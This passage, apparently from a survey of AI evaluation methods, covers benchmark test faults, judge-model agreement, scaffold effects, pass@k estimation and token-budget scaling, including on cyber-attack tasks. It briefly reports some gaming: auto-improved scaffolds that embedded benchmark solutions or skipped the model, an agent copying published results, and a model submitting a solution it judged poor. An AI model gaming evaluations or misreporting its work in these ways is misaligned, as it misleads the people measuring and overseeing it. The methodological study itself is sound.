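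The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points before the adjustment. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones.

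Errors in the tests don't seem to explain most of this gap. Maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the problem, which better tests might have caught. But they also rejected working code for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, so the same formula could not convert test scores into acceptance rates for every model. METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, since the models had only one attempt and no feedback from the maintainers.

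Tests can also reject correct solutions. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. One set of tests requires a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. The faulty tasks make up at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, more than the 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI had estimated.

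OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, some of the benchmark's tests reject correct work and others accept incomplete work. These errors can partly cancel in a total score, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the tests are sound.

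### Partial credit

SWE-bench Verified marks each task all or nothing, but other benchmarks give partial credit. Suppose that a task has *k* steps, and a model completes each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. If each step earns an equal share of the marks, the expected score is *q*. If the model has to complete every step, the expected score is *q*ᵏ. In percent:

| Partial credit (*q*) | All or nothing, 10 steps | All or nothing, 20 steps |
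|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11 | 1 |
| 90 | 35 | 12 |
| 95 | 60 | 36 |
| 99 | 90 | 82 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90 to 95 percent adds 5 points under partial credit and 25 under all-or-nothing marking with ten steps. The same model can therefore appear to improve slowly or quickly, depending on the marking rule. Under these assumptions, however, the two scores measure the same quantity on different scales. Anyone who knows the number of steps, *k*, can convert one score into the other, and the models rank in the same order under both.

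Partial credit and all-or-nothing marking can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose that one model makes exactly one mistake in every ten-step task, while another completes 80 percent of tasks perfectly and fails every step of the rest. With partial credit they score 90 and 80, but with all-or-nothing marking they score 0 and 80. Neither total can be converted into the other, because the totals don't show how each model's mistakes are spread across tasks. An evaluator who has kept the marks for every step can calculate both scores.

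### How reliable judge models are

Judge models avoid many problems with rigid marking, but they make mistakes of their own. Researchers often measure a judge's agreement with people using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If 90 percent of answers are correct and a judge passes everything, it agrees with an accurate human 90 percent of the time, but kappa is 0.

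AI judges do well when they only have to identify which answer a model gave. In Hasan and Lwowski's study, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with a human on 127 of 130 replies, a kappa of 0.956. Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, and every model's average score changed by less than a point.

Judging an agent's conduct is harder. In the government institutes' joint exercise, judge models and humans often disagreed. Evaluators often don't report enough to tell how serious such problems are. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

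High overall agreement can still leave a comparison unfair. Let *s* be the share of outputs that are really correct, *a* the share of wrong outputs that the judge passes, and *b* the share of correct outputs that it fails. The measured score is then

*s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

If a model's true score *s* is 60 percent, and the judge passes a share *a* of 10 percent of wrong answers and fails a share *b* of 2 percent of correct ones, the measured score is 62.8 percent. When *a* and *b* are the same for every model, an evaluator can estimate them from one human-marked sample and correct all the scores. But if one model's style leads the judge to pass 20 percent of its wrong answers, that model scores 66.8 percent, though it is also correct 60 percent of the time. The evaluator then needs a human-marked sample for each model.

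### Error or a different measurand

As a rule of thumb, evaluators can keep the outputs and have them marked again by someone who knows the stated task but not the model or the earlier marks. If the original rule parsed an answer incorrectly or rejected a solution that meets the stated requirements, the difference between the scores is a marking error. The misplaced lines in *The IOL-AI Challenge* and the unmentioned function name in SWE-bench Verified are errors of this kind. If reproducing both scores requires two standards of success, such as passing tests and satisfying a maintainer, the scores measure different quantities.

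Changing the prompt changes the model's outputs, so both sets of outputs need to be regraded under the same sound rule before their scores are compared. If the scores still differ by more than they do between repeated runs of one prompt, the wording affected what the model did. That difference is ordinary variation if the quantity is defined as the mean score over many prompts, but the scores measure different quantities if it is defined as performance with one fixed prompt.

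The rule of thumb works only if the task description settles what counts as success. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts unreadable answers as wrong because it partly tests whether models follow instructions. A correct answer in the wrong format may also be useless if another program has to read it. Competent readers can also disagree, as METR's maintainers did with earlier decisions to accept human-written code.

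Re-marking old outputs under a stricter standard doesn't show how a model would perform if the prompt stated that standard. A model that left out documentation might have written it if instructed to. For models A and B, re-marking could reveal faults in the tests that P and Q share. But if those tests are sound, model A's 300 extra passes under Q come from programs it did not produce under P.

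## Scaffolds, tools and computing environments

If the tests are sound, model A's 15-point gain from protocol P to protocol Q must come from the scaffold or the extra rounds. A scaffold can affect a score more than prompt wording does, because it acts in every round and each round changes the model's input in the next.

### What happens in each round

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a scaffold as three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one carries out its requests, and one ends the run. Together they run the loop from the calendar example:

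1. The scaffold assembles the model's input from instructions, descriptions of the tools, and as much of the earlier record as it keeps.
2. The model requests an action.
3. The scaffold carries it out and records the result.
4. The scaffold checks whether to stop. If so, the grader receives whatever the model has submitted. If not, the loop starts again.

A scaffold's instructions can conflict with the benchmark's. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, asks for a blank answer when a model cannot find the information. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a scaffold that instead asked for an answer with a separate marker set to "false". Some models then explained why they were abstaining and lost marks because the explanation counted as an answer. Conflicting length limits can even stop a model from running. *DCAS* (2026), a study of open coding models,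 reports that two models could not run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, until the researchers found a workaround. The maximum text length set in the models' training conflicted with a fixed limit in Claude Code.

Tool format affects the second step. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, takes one action per turn and names each argument a tool needs, while Terminus 2 requires the model to put several commands in one structured message. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), which tests agents on software upgrades, most models scored higher with OpenHands, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 7.9 points. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus scored higher with Terminus 2, by 2.6 and 4.3 points respectively.

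A scaffold can do the work that a benchmark is supposed to test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from a service designed to return errors and duplicates. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result. With this scaffold, seven models, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Fable 5, submitted byte-identical files on one task. When the researchers left all those steps to the models, accuracy on the same task ranged from 0 to 1.

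They conclude that a score supports a claim about a model's ability only if the model itself makes the decisions the test is meant to measure. But leaving everything to the model can make the score depend on an unrelated skill. Llama-3.3-70B retrieved about 83 percent of the records when a scaffold handled the paging and wrote the file, but it submitted an empty file when it had to write out the records itself.

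Models can easily lose marks at the last step, submission. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that ended 155 of SWE-bench Lite's 300 tasks without submitting any change to the code. With a scaffold that its developers had adapted to the model, that number fell to 64, and the success rate rose from 24.7 to 35.0 percent. The model solved only 31 more tasks with 91 fewer empty submissions, so missing submissions explain only part of its low score.

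### Time horizons with four scaffolds

METR reports results as time horizons. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

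P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the agent should solve 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks. The agent itself may finish a two-hour task much faster.

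METR mostly uses two general scaffolds. ReAct is the plain loop described above. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals, and the scaffold then carries out the one rated best. Critics suspected that these scaffolds understated what models could do, because developers had put far more work into their own products. In February 2026, METR therefore compared ReAct with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex (OpenAI's coding scaffold) for GPT-5.

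Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results, with replacement, and recalculates the horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, which favours Triframe, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. METR had already rescored some runs in which its software rejected correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the result for Claude Code.

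Judging by the logs, the products seem not to have done better because developers built them for people who check the work as it goes along, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed its four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

A non-significant difference does not show that two scaffolds are equivalent. METR's preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. So METR compared each developer's product with the general scaffold that seemed to suit its model better. The result is good evidence that a well-chosen simple scaffold can perform about as well as a specialised one, but it doesn't show that every scaffold would.

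*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models. Its baseline is mini-SWE-agent, which has roughly 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line. On 58 chains of coding requests, no other scaffold raised any model's success rate. Across 12 comparisons, the change ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 in OpenHands to a loss of 29.3 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex. Five of the changes were clear losses, and the other seven were compatible with no effect.

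Scaffolds used to matter more on ordinary coding tasks. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, published SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent depending on the scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8 percent with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6 percent with the much more elaborate OpenHands.

### Larger differences

Other comparisons have found large effects, though some of them are weak evidence. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, using its four built-in scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved one model's average reward by as much as 0.267. It also changed the models' ranking, with GPT-4o tying Sonnet under one scaffold and coming last under another.

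Each combination had 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. None of the significance tests detected an effect. Even if exactly four tasks had changed, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. The difference is also the largest of 18 possible comparisons between two scaffolds for the same model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues offer the numbers only as estimates.

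Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a larger experiment and preregistered its design and predictions. GAIA's questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models on 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2) questions, with three attempts at each, under three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner-actor-rater design, and a planner-executor design that writes a full plan before acting. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions.

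| Model | All runs | Without runs affected by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The fault occurred when Anthropic's service returned an error code that the testing software could not read. It mostly affected the two scaffolds with planners. Counting the crashed runs as wrong answers understates those scaffolds' performance, but excluding the runs may overstate it if the crashes came on harder questions. The real gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

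Even then, much of Opus's gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organise the work. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct ran with a web browser while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did about equally well with those two. The organisation clearly mattered for Haiku, which scored only 22.6 percent on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, well below its results with either of the other scaffolds.

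Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, contrary to the registered plan. About 6 percent of the planned runs never finished. The prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold failed on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap after the faulty runs were excluded.

The clearest case of a scaffold suiting one model and not another comes from Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Their 39 tasks ask an agent to rerun the code behind a research paper and report a result. These are the percentages solved:

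| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| OpenCode | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| CORE-Agent | 51.3 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 leads by one task in each of the first two rows, which could easily be chance, but it trails by 19 tasks in the third, which could not easily be chance. The models' reasoning settings varied somewhat between scaffolds, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A rule for converting OpenCode scores into CORE-Agent scores would have to turn two nearly equal scores into 51 and 100.

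The logs show part of the cause. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 took 56 percent of its answers from an image of a figure, compared with 1 percent in Codex. Reading a figure worked well after the original code had run cleanly, but it gave the right answer only about half the time when used as a fallback because the code would not run.

A model can also get the same total score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1 percent of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and the same share with OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. Some of those differences must be ordinary variation between runs.

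### Average effects and pairings

An average over many models can hide effects like these. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed results from many benchmarks and found a difference of 0.451 in raw score between the best and worst models, compared with 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds. Its analysis assumes that each scaffold has the same effect on every model, so a scaffold that adds 20 points to one model's score and takes 20 from another's would appear to have no effect.

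The ratio also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers include. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, on which the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* used a larger set of results from the same project to estimate how closely model rankings would agree between two scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. The estimate was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, the predecessor of Nadgir and colleagues' benchmark, and 0.151 for Online Mind2Web, though the second estimate is very imprecise (95 percent interval 0.004 to 0.577).

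Adding tasks to Online Mind2Web would not help much. It would reduce the uncertainty from which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, but if BrowserUse works particularly well with Claude, it will do so on the new tasks too.

### The machine as part of the protocol

An agent's commands run on a real computer, so a model that writes a good program can still fail if the computer stops the program. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tests this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each come with recommended memory and processing power. Anthropic ran one Claude model with one scaffold under six resource settings, which ranged from shutting down a task the moment it exceeded the recommendation to setting no limit at all.

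Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent of tasks at the strictest setting to 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources, but the success rate did not change significantly because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. When the limit was then removed, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so the extra resources must also have let the model solve tasks in new ways. In total, the success rate rose 6 points from the strictest setting to no limit. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase added only 1.54 points.

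Whether running out of memory counts as the model's failure depends on the protocol's memory rules. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the machine runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library. If the protocol sets a firm limit and the model can find out what it is, choosing the heavy packages is a mistake, and a score of zero is fair.

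Under Anthropic's strict setting, a momentary spike in memory use ends a run that would have continued on the benchmark's official leaderboard, where the system tolerates brief excesses. Both settings fitted the written protocol, because the published recommendation did not say how to enforce the memory limit. This is definitional uncertainty, which a more detailed protocol would remove. Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher amount at which the system ends the run, set so that scores at the two levels agree within noise. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the resource settings match.

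Some faults in the environment test skills that the task was not meant to test. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' tasks, the data links in CORE-Agent's workspace pointed to the wrong place. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed, repaired the links and passed. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Repairing links is useful in real work, so an evaluator could defend counting GPT-5.4's failure, but only if every model faces the same fault.

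Agents often run into obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents met at least one such obstacle in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, though the obstacle did not always cause the failure.

The programming interface used to access the model is also part of the environment. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use.

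### One scaffold for all models or one for each

When every model is given the same scaffold, the models still differ in how well their training fits it. *DCAS* tested four open models that developers had fine-tuned for coding, and each performed worse in at least one scaffold that was not part of its training. This was true even of a model trained on records in many formats. A poor fit is a disadvantage for a company that has already chosen its scaffold, but for someone interested in the underlying model, it may lower the score for an irrelevant reason.

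Evaluators who want a common scaffold usually pick a very simple one. SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses Terminus 2 for every model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a compromise, a plain loop with a command line and two editing tools, one in the style Anthropic uses and one in the style OpenAI uses. The test machine has no internet access, and Epoch AI deletes the later history of each project so that a model can't look up the human solution.

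Epoch AI introduced this setup in February 2026, changing the scaffold, environment and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It then retested important models and removed the older results from its default graph. Mixing old and new scores in one graph would have made the change of protocol look like progress in AI. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the effect of switching scaffolds on this benchmark at up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

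The alternative is to run each model in the scaffold that suits it best, which isn't always the one its developer made. In *When Agents Fail*, a MiniMax model did better on one benchmark in OpenAI's Codex than in either of the scaffolds native to the models tested. So evaluators have to search for the best match, and the search can produce misleading gains. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied scaffolds that a program had improved, and attributed 89 percent of the average gain to overfitting. Some of the scaffolds contained ready-made solutions to the benchmark's problems, and the most extreme no longer called the model.

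Tailoring a scaffold to a model can produce real gains. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a study of security agents, a scaffold built for another model raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, and one built for Gemma itself raised it by 32.2. The first scaffold lowered GPT-OSS-120B's rate by 12.2 points.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much evaluators gain by matching existing scaffolds to models. They ran ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. To avoid rewarding lucky results, they chose scaffolds on some of the tasks and compared them on the rest. Choosing a scaffold for each model, rather than using the best shared one, changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 to 2.7 points.

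A common scaffold therefore need not lower scores much, provided that evaluators choose it well. A poor choice can put particular models at a large disadvantage. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose, another of the seven. Stronger models mostly varied less in average score. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, scored between 66.5 and 73.1, although the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points.

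METR follows a similar rule when it measures time horizons. It picks a scaffold for each model on a small set of development tasks, then measures the model's horizon on a separate, larger set. As with prompts tuned to each model, comparisons between models are fair only if METR puts similar effort into each model's scaffold.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends that benchmarks either fix one scaffold or run every model with several and report how much of the variation comes from each source. Using several scaffolds would help with models A and B, because protocol Q differs from P in two ways. Two more protocols could be added, one that summarises old steps within P's number of rounds and one that deletes them but allows twice as many rounds. The results would show whether model A gained its 15 points from the summaries, from the extra rounds, or only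 from having both.

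## Sampling, compute budgets and claims about maximum performance

Besides allowing more rounds, as protocol Q does, an evaluator can give a model more compute by letting it write more reasoning before each action or by running it several times on each task. Either choice can raise a score by tens of points and change which of two models scores higher.

### Ways to spend compute

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls roughly how much a model writes for itself before it answers. The blogger thezvi's post *GPT-5.6* describes two high settings for that OpenAI model, Max and Ultra. Ultra is the higher of the two and lets the model start sub-agents to work on parts of a task. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark as a single model and 91.9 in Ultra mode. A setting that starts other agents does part of what a scaffold does, so "the same model at higher effort" can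 mean a different system.

Some evaluators report a model's best result across such settings. Epoch AI does this for each of the 59 benchmarks in its capabilities index, to capture the upper end of what each model can do. But the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If a model does equally well at four settings, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the four will be about 3 points too high on average. The score of a model tested at only one setting doesn't have this upward bias.

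Repeated sampling means running a model several times on the same task. It needs a temperature above 0, since otherwise the attempts would mostly be copies. The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one small model did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100. A higher temperature makes each attempt less reliable but more varied, and variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed.

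The evaluator must then turn several answers into one score. One way is majority voting, which scores only the most common answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60 percent of the time, the majority of five attempts is right 68 percent of the time. If it gets the question right 40 percent of the time, voting lowers the rate to 32 percent. Voting is also hard to apply to computer programs, because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

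Another rule counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Chen and colleagues compared this rule with others on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7 percent with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5 percent if the researchers used the tests to pick out a working program, but only 44.5 percent if they submitted the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. That program often failed even when another of the 100 worked.

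### Estimating success over several attempts

Researchers call the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds pass@*k*. To estimate it for one task, the evaluator makes *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the *c* that are correct. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of these choices contain only failures. Therefore

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

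and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

With ten attempts, three of them correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92 percent. Substituting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ instead gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or 83 percent. Chen and colleagues showed that this second method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is convex in *p*, so overestimates and underestimates of *p* do not cancel. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@*k* exists when the number of attempts, *n*, is smaller than *k*.

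The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises applying it to the test cases of a single program, as if each test were a new attempt. An agent that revises its work after seeing an earlier attempt fail also breaks the assumption.

### When more attempts reverse a ranking

Suppose that model U solves every task with probability 0.5, while model V always solves 60 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest. These are their expected scores when one success is enough:

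| Attempts per task | Model U | Model V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 60 |
| 5 | 97 | 60 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 60 |

V leads by 10 points at one attempt and trails by 37 at five. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The one-attempt score is the share of tasks a model solves on a typical try, while the five-attempt score is the share it solves at least once in five tries. Someone who can easily check answers should prefer U, and someone who must act on the first answer should prefer V. If all five attempts had to succeed, U would score 3 and V would still score 60.

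A model's score at one attempt does not determine its score at five. A third model that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 50 at one attempt, like U, and still score 50 at five. Calculating the score at five requires the success probability *p*ᵢ for each task, since pass@*k* is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks.

Since 2025, researchers have argued over real reversals of this kind in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model during training when a program confirms its answer. Such training usually raises the score at one attempt, but Yue and colleagues reported that it failed to improve pass@*k* at large *k*, and concluded that it had not taught models anything fundamentally new. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found mixed results. On problems from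 AIME, a US mathematics competition, a small trained model's pass@*k* curve crossed that of the model before training, while a larger trained model stayed ahead of its untrained version throughout.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether such reversals could be chance. Yang computed a confidence band for the whole curve of differences, because estimates at neighbouring values of *k* reuse the same attempts and separate error bars at each *k* cannot settle the question. A reversal counted only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some *k* and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one passed, by a narrow margin, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons.

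The token limit could determine whether a reversal appeared. On the same 1,000 problems, the trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B showed no reversal at a limit of 8,000 tokens, an apparent reversal without statistical support at 16,000, and a statistically supported one at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6 percent of the original model's answers and 12.2 percent of DeepScaleR's, so it hid some of what the original model could do. Yang concludes that the limit is part of the quantity that pass@*k* estimates.

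Some reversals persisted under better conditions. On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, two small trained models fell behind the original model between 11 and 63 attempts, but there was no clear evidence that two larger ones did. Two of the AIME problems illustrate the cause. The original model solved each of them 14 times in 128 attempts, while one trained model solved the first 105 times and never solved the second. Training had moved these problems towards the all-or-nothing pattern of model V. Yang traces the losses at large *k* to the 2 to 3 percent of problems on which a trained model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

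### Scores at larger token budgets

A larger budget can also go into one long attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran three Claude Opus models, from 4 to 4.6, and three GPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks in a plain ReAct loop. The scaffold summarised old steps when the record grew long, and a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run.

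The table shows the average gain from extending the budget past the level that published evaluations typically use. The last column divides the gain by log₁₀ of the ratio between the two budgets, so that the five benchmarks can be compared.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
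| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks rise little when budgets exceed typical levels. For Terminal-Bench, this conclusion depends on which budget counts as typical. The gain is small mainly because the largest budget is only about a third bigger than the typical one, and published evaluations also use budgets as low as 932,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

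These scores also rest on the assumption that somebody can recognise a right answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model got no feedback. When they counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Telling the model whether each submission was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

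Cybersecurity tasks show some of the largest effects of token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the score. For around 8 percent of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

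A token cap affects estimates of progress as well as individual scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier's 80 percent time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60 percent steeper. For example, a horizon that doubled every 4.8 months at the lower cap would double every 3 months at the higher one.

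### Whether the curves level off

Some score curves level off as the budget grows, while others are still rising at the largest budget tested. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the slope at the end of each curve from the gain over the last doubling of the budget. A rise from 60.0 to 60.6 over that doubling corresponds to 0.6/0.301, or 2 points per tenfold increase. They treated a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase as levelling off. By this rule, all six models had levelled off on HealthBench, and none had on Terminal-Bench. None of ten models had levelled off on AISI's short cyber tasks, which they tested with up to 50 million tokens.

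Results on longer simulated attacks are less uniform. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau for seven models released up to February 2026. When McFadyen and colleagues examined the 32-step attack with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, two of five models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have got stuck, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

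Extra tokens have sometimes mattered less on METR's software tasks. In November 2025, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, and found that tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly.

More compute may still help when a curve is flat. In the AISI experiment, a second model ended a run when it classified three consecutive submissions as equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92 percent of the runs without feedback ended this way, so most never used their full budget. A protocol that pushed the tested model to try a new approach might have kept the curve rising.

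The shape of a curve plotting score against budget can also depend on how evaluators draw it. They usually run a model once with a large budget and note when it succeeded, rather than running it again at every smaller budget. In METR's curves, some models' scores jump near the end because the scaffold reminds the model to submit before its tokens run out. A model with a smaller budget would have received the reminder sooner, so the curve may understate its score at that budget.

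### A curve or a single score

A curve of score against budget is more informative for most purposes than a score at a single budget. It shows whether a low score is close to a plateau or only a lower bound, and readers can look up the score at their own budget. It also shows where two models' curves cross.

But a curve still applies only to one scaffold and one way of dividing the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Using ten short runs raised the average score from 41.7 to 60.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3 to 70.1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with the short runs. A total such as "ten million tokens" therefore doesn't fully describe a budget, because it omits how the tokens were divided. METR also warns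 that differences between programming interfaces and scaffolds can make token counts misleading for comparing models.

AISI still uses a single budget when it tracks progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The capped time horizon is a method-defined quantity, and AISI includes the cap when it explains what the figure means. It is a poor estimate of what a well-funded attacker could get from a model.

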